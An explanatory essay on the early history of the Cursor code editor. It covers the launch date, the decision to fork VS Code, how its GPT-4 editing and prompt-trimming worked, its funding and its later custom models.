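Cursor probably launched publicly in March 2023. Lake (2026), in *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline*, reports that the founders built the prototype in about two weeks at the end of 2022. Truell told Lenny's Podcast that after about five weeks the team worked only in Cursor. They then let a few outsiders test it briefly and launched it, he thought, three months after writing the first line of code. If they started in mid-December, they launched in mid-March.

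Records from the time fit this. The public code repository dates from 12 March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. On 27 March, Cursor's *Changelog* (2023) announced a paid plan for people who wanted to avoid server capacity limits, so by then Cursor had enough users to strain its servers. Contrary Research also gives March as the launch date.

The Latent Space host who gave January as the date may have been thinking of an early announcement or the test version, since the first five weeks would have ended that month. Fortune places the launch about 20 months before January 2025, which implies a third date, May 2023. That is too late, because Cursor was already selling subscriptions in March.

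### From a hand-built editor to a fork

Truell says the founders wrote the first editor from scratch, which is a slight exaggeration because they used CodeMirror, a ready-made component for editing code in web pages. Cursor's published setup instructions for outside developers also called for an existing search program and language servers, which are programs that analyse code for an editor. The founders still had to provide everything programmers expect, including support for many programming languages, error checking, a command line and connections to remote computers.

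On 6 April, 25 days after the repository appeared, the company replaced this editor with a fork of VSCodium, a community version of VS Code without Microsoft's branding and usage tracking. According to the changelog, the team could now concentrate on AI and rely on VS Code for mature text editing. Truell said that feedback from the first users largely prompted the switch, and compared it to how many browsers build on Google's Chromium. Users probably missed their extensions, because a month later the company described one-click import of VS Code extensions as "highly requested" in the changelog. The company had published the old editor's source code but kept the new version closed, according to a later note from Cursor.

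The fork also came with better tools for finding things in code. When a programmer clicks on the name of a function defined in another file, VS Code sends the name's position to a language server, which returns the file and line where the definition begins. Sanger told Latent Space that the team was giving language models the same tools, so that a model could follow a name to its definition, and that this improved results dramatically. But extensions can use language servers too, so this was a better reason to build on VS Code than to fork it.

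### Why not an extension?

Most start-ups in the field wrote extensions for VS Code, which programmers could add without changing editors. Sanger thought this was too risky because Microsoft owned both the editor and Copilot. He had heard that GitHub couldn't make Copilot show suggestions several lines long until the VS Code team changed the editor. GitHub could ask for that change, but a start-up had no such influence. Sanger added that Microsoft let only Copilot use some other VS Code functions.

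He also wanted Cursor to suggest edits away from the programmer's cursor, which extensions could not display. Copilot completed the text at the cursor, but changing one line often means changing or deleting another. For example, someone who renames "price" to "net_price" in the last line of a function may need to make the same change three lines up. Cursor's team had already built a way to show such edits and was training models to predict them.

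Extensions also had smaller drawbacks. Sanger admired the coding assistant from Sourcegraph, a rival company, but to let users edit code in place, it had to reuse VS Code's boxes for code-review comments. He thought such "paper cuts" added up.

Truell made a more general argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said the founders expected better models to change programming entirely. They could not know which parts of the editor they would need to redesign, so they wanted control of all of it.

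In 2023, users had to change editors immediately for benefits that lay mostly in the future, which weakened the case for a separate editor. Sanger conceded that what Cursor then offered "isn't that much different" from what people could get in VS Code. In *⟨ Cursor.sh ⟩*, Saplin recalls first thinking "Why would anyone create yet another editor?" and then that VS Code already had plenty of AI extensions. He tried Cursor anyway and soon used it every day instead of VS Code.

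Anysphere released the promised edit suggestions, first as Copilot++ and later as Cursor Tab. Sanger was right that the owner of the editor decides what is possible in it, but the advantage he gained by forking lasted only until Microsoft added similar suggestions to Copilot in 2025.

### Dependence on Microsoft

A fork gives a company control over its copy of the code, but Cursor's engineers have to merge in Microsoft's improvements to the original to benefit from them. In mid-2023 Cursor moved to a newer version of VSCodium to get security updates. Later that year, after requests on its forum, it moved to VS Code 1.83.1 so that the newest extensions would work. According to the changelog, the second move broke remote connections to old Linux systems, and the team had to fix them.

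Extensions still cause problems for Cursor. Microsoft's terms reserve its extension store for its own products, and in 2025 its C and C++ extension stopped working in forks, including Cursor. Cursor now has its own store and has to police it. Plushcap's *Cursor Blog*, an index of Anysphere's posts, lists an October 2026 security notice about a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's store.

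In 2025 Microsoft published the code of Copilot's chat extension under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even in a fork. It has also made VS Code more like Cursor. The editor now has a window for directing coding agents, still in preview, and lets users connect their own accounts with model providers (GitHub, 2026). Programmers therefore have less reason to leave VS Code than they did in 2023.

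Agents have further weakened the argument for a separate editor, because many of them now work outside any editor. According to Sacra, Cursor's users can start agents from a phone, Slack or GitHub, and the company says that cloud agents create more than 30% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) it merges internally. These agents work on remote computers, so VS Code's restrictions on displaying suggestions don't affect them.

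People still have to check the result, though. Truell argued in 2025 that programmers would want one place to send an agent off to work, pull in its changes, edit them quickly and perhaps send it off again. He also said the company had built its own editor because it believed editors would have to change. That is a fair argument for owning a place to review code, but that place need not be a fork of VS Code. Forking looks most justified in the first two or three years, when Cursor's main attraction was that it helped people as they typed.

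### One edit in August 2023

The main way to change code in Cursor was a command called Command-K, after the keys that started it. Suppose a programmer has written this function in Python:

```python
def average(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

It crashes if the list of prices is empty, because it then divides by zero. With the two-model method that Sanger described to Latent Space, a request to fix it would go like this:

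1. The programmer selects the function, presses Command-K and types "return 0 if the list is empty".
2. Cursor sends GPT-4 a prompt containing the instruction, the selected code and other material that might help.
3. GPT-4 drafts a diff, which is a list of lines to add and remove. Here it should add a check for an empty list between the two existing lines.
4. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, repairs mistakes in the draft.
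5. Cursor shows the proposed change inside the file, and the programmer accepts or rejects it.

The repair step was there because GPT-4 had trouble with line numbers. If the check in this example lands one line too low, it comes after the "return" line and never runs, so the function still crashes. Cursor could have asked GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function instead. The delay would hardly matter for two lines, but for 200 lines the programmer would have to wait while the model repeated code that wasn't changing. Sanger said diffs were much faster when they worked but gave lower-quality edits. One theory he mentioned was that a model thinks more when it writes more tokens.

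He presented this as one technique for edits and didn't say that every Command-K request used it. Most users had GPT-3.5 as their main model, while paying users could choose GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 he preferred Microsoft's Azure service, which let Cursor write the start of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. This made it easy to insert code in the middle of a line, which was impossible through the usual chat format.

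The founders had decided to build Cursor because of GPT-4, but many early users did not have access to it. From 30 March, users of the old editor could enter their own OpenAI key and use GPT-4 if their account included it. On 14 April, after the move to the fork, the changelog still listed GPT-4 support as "coming soon". By 4 May, GPT-4 was available for one feature, which generated a new project from a description. Months later, this feature still struggled to produce large, complex projects, according to Cursor's *Better Docs Management, Staged Rollouts*.

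Speed mattered too. On 10 August the changelog announced a fast mode that made Command-K about a second quicker.

### Chat and the 4,096-token limit

Cursor had a chat panel beside the code for questions and longer discussions. A user could type @ and a name to add a file or a programming tool's documentation to the prompt. The documentation helped with versions of a tool that were missing from the model's training data. Cursor kept a searchable copy of the latest documentation for popular tools, and users could add other documentation by pasting in its web address.

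Users could also write standing instructions for the model. The team added this feature partly for themselves, because they built Cursor's interface with a toolkit called Solid and GPT-4 kept assuming they used React, a more popular one. Other users told the model to explain code in their own language.

Choosing relevant code automatically was harder. When a user asked about a whole codebase, Cursor searched for relevant passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. One of the Latent Space hosts noticed that it fetched the project's licence file every time. Sanger blamed the basic embeddings Cursor was probably using, and said the team was working on better search. On 30 August, eight days after the interview came out, Anysphere announced in the changelog that users could now see which passages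 Cursor had shown GPT-4, so they could at least spot such mistakes.

All this material had to fit in the prompt, which in Sanger's example could hold at most 4,096 tokens. He described an internal tool for choosing what to leave out, called Priompt, short for "priority prompting". A programmer might set it to drop the oldest chat messages first and then start cutting the file, while keeping the most recent messages.

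To illustrate that rule with made-up numbers, suppose a user asks a 100-token question about a 2,500-token file after 12 earlier messages of 200 tokens each. The total is 5,000 tokens, 904 over the limit, so Priompt drops the five oldest messages and the prompt shrinks to 4,000. If the file had 4,500 tokens, dropping messages would not be enough. Priompt might keep the question and the last two messages, which together take up 500 tokens, and cut the file to 3,596.

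Sanger compared this to designing a web page for both phones and large monitors, since the same rules had to produce a good prompt whatever space was available. By October the team was planning for a larger space and far more material. Asif wrote in *Our problems* that for each request Cursor would gather 500,000 tokens from open files, error messages, past edits and other sources. A fast model that the company was training would then pick the most relevant 8,000.

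### Five people and $8 million

The first two outside users disliked Cursor. Truell said that some early testers "ran away from us kicking and screaming", but a few programmers began to use it every day, and the team improved it with their help. He recalled on Lenny's Podcast that the public launch drew an immediate rush of interest, although the founders had expected to build for a couple of hundred people for a long time. He also said that growth felt slow at first. Both could be true, since steady percentage growth from a small base adds few customers in the early months.

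Anysphere had five people in San Francisco in August 2023, so if that figure includes all four founders, they had hired only one person. Truell later thought they had hired too slowly. The podcast Latent Space quoted several enthusiastic users that August, including one who wrote of "illegal levels of productivity", but it had picked these comments to introduce its guest. Asif's figures from 12 October are better evidence of use. By then Cursor had indexed 150,000 codebases for search, although one person may have several codebases, and many people may have tried Cursor only once.

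The company announced an $8 million seed round in October 2023. According to McKay's *Anysphere Raises $8M to Build Cursor, an AI-Powered IDE*, the OpenAI Startup Fund led the round, and the other investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Arash Ferdowsi, a co-founder of Dropbox. Anysphere's *We Raised $8M from OpenAI* attributes the whole sum to OpenAI, which can't be quite right if the others also invested.

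Both sources put Anysphere's total funding at $11 million, so it had raised about $3 million elsewhere. Contrary Research reports that $400,000 of this came in April 2022. It says the money was for starting work on Cursor, but the founders had not yet turned to code editors, so it more likely went into one of the earlier projects. Converge's $1 million may be another part of the $3 million.

McKay reports annual recurring revenue of $1 million. At $20 a month, a price Cursor later charged for its Pro plan, that would be about 4,200 subscribers. Investors were therefore paying mostly for what Cursor might become. Anysphere wrote that it wanted an editor that made it impossible to write bugs and could turn 50 lines of pseudocode (a rough outline of a program) into 2,000 lines of finished changes.

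### From renting models to training them

In 2023 Cursor relied mainly on OpenAI's models. Sanger expected most companies with AI products to do the same, perhaps training them further for their own purposes. Truell told Lenny's Podcast that the founders had not planned to develop any models for the editor. They knew from experience how much work it took to train one from scratch, and thought that work would be wasted when others already offered excellent models.

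They changed course gradually, starting with jobs for which the large models were too slow or expensive. The clearest case was Tab, the feature that suggests edits. It had to show a new prediction within 300 milliseconds of every keystroke, and general models weren't trained to predict a programmer's next edit. Because Tab's model takes in a lot of code but outputs very little, the team saved computation with a sparse design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters.

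By 2025 Cursor was also using its own models alongside the large ones. Some searched the codebase for passages to put in the prompt. Others turned a large model's rough sketch of a change into a complete diff, much as GPT-3.5 had repaired GPT-4's drafts two years earlier. Truell said "every magic moment" in Cursor now involved a custom model in some way.

Truell explained that the company generally made its custom models by further training the best existing ones, which were often open. The company said less about how it made Composer, a model for coding agents that it released in October 2025. Willison (2025) noted that the announcement left out whether Cursor had trained Composer from scratch. When someone asked Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, directly, he replied only that the company focused mainly on the later stages of training.

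The question came up again with Composer 2 in March 2026. Within a week of its release, users discovered that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed this and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into Kimi, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been "a miss". Truell had described the same method a year earlier, so the company had little reason to keep quiet about it.

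By June 2026 Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch, with 10 to 20 times as much computing power as it had ever used. Truell wanted agents that could work on a whole project for days and return it finished and tested. A lack of data had held back the CAD models, but code is plentiful, and SpaceX could provide the chips.
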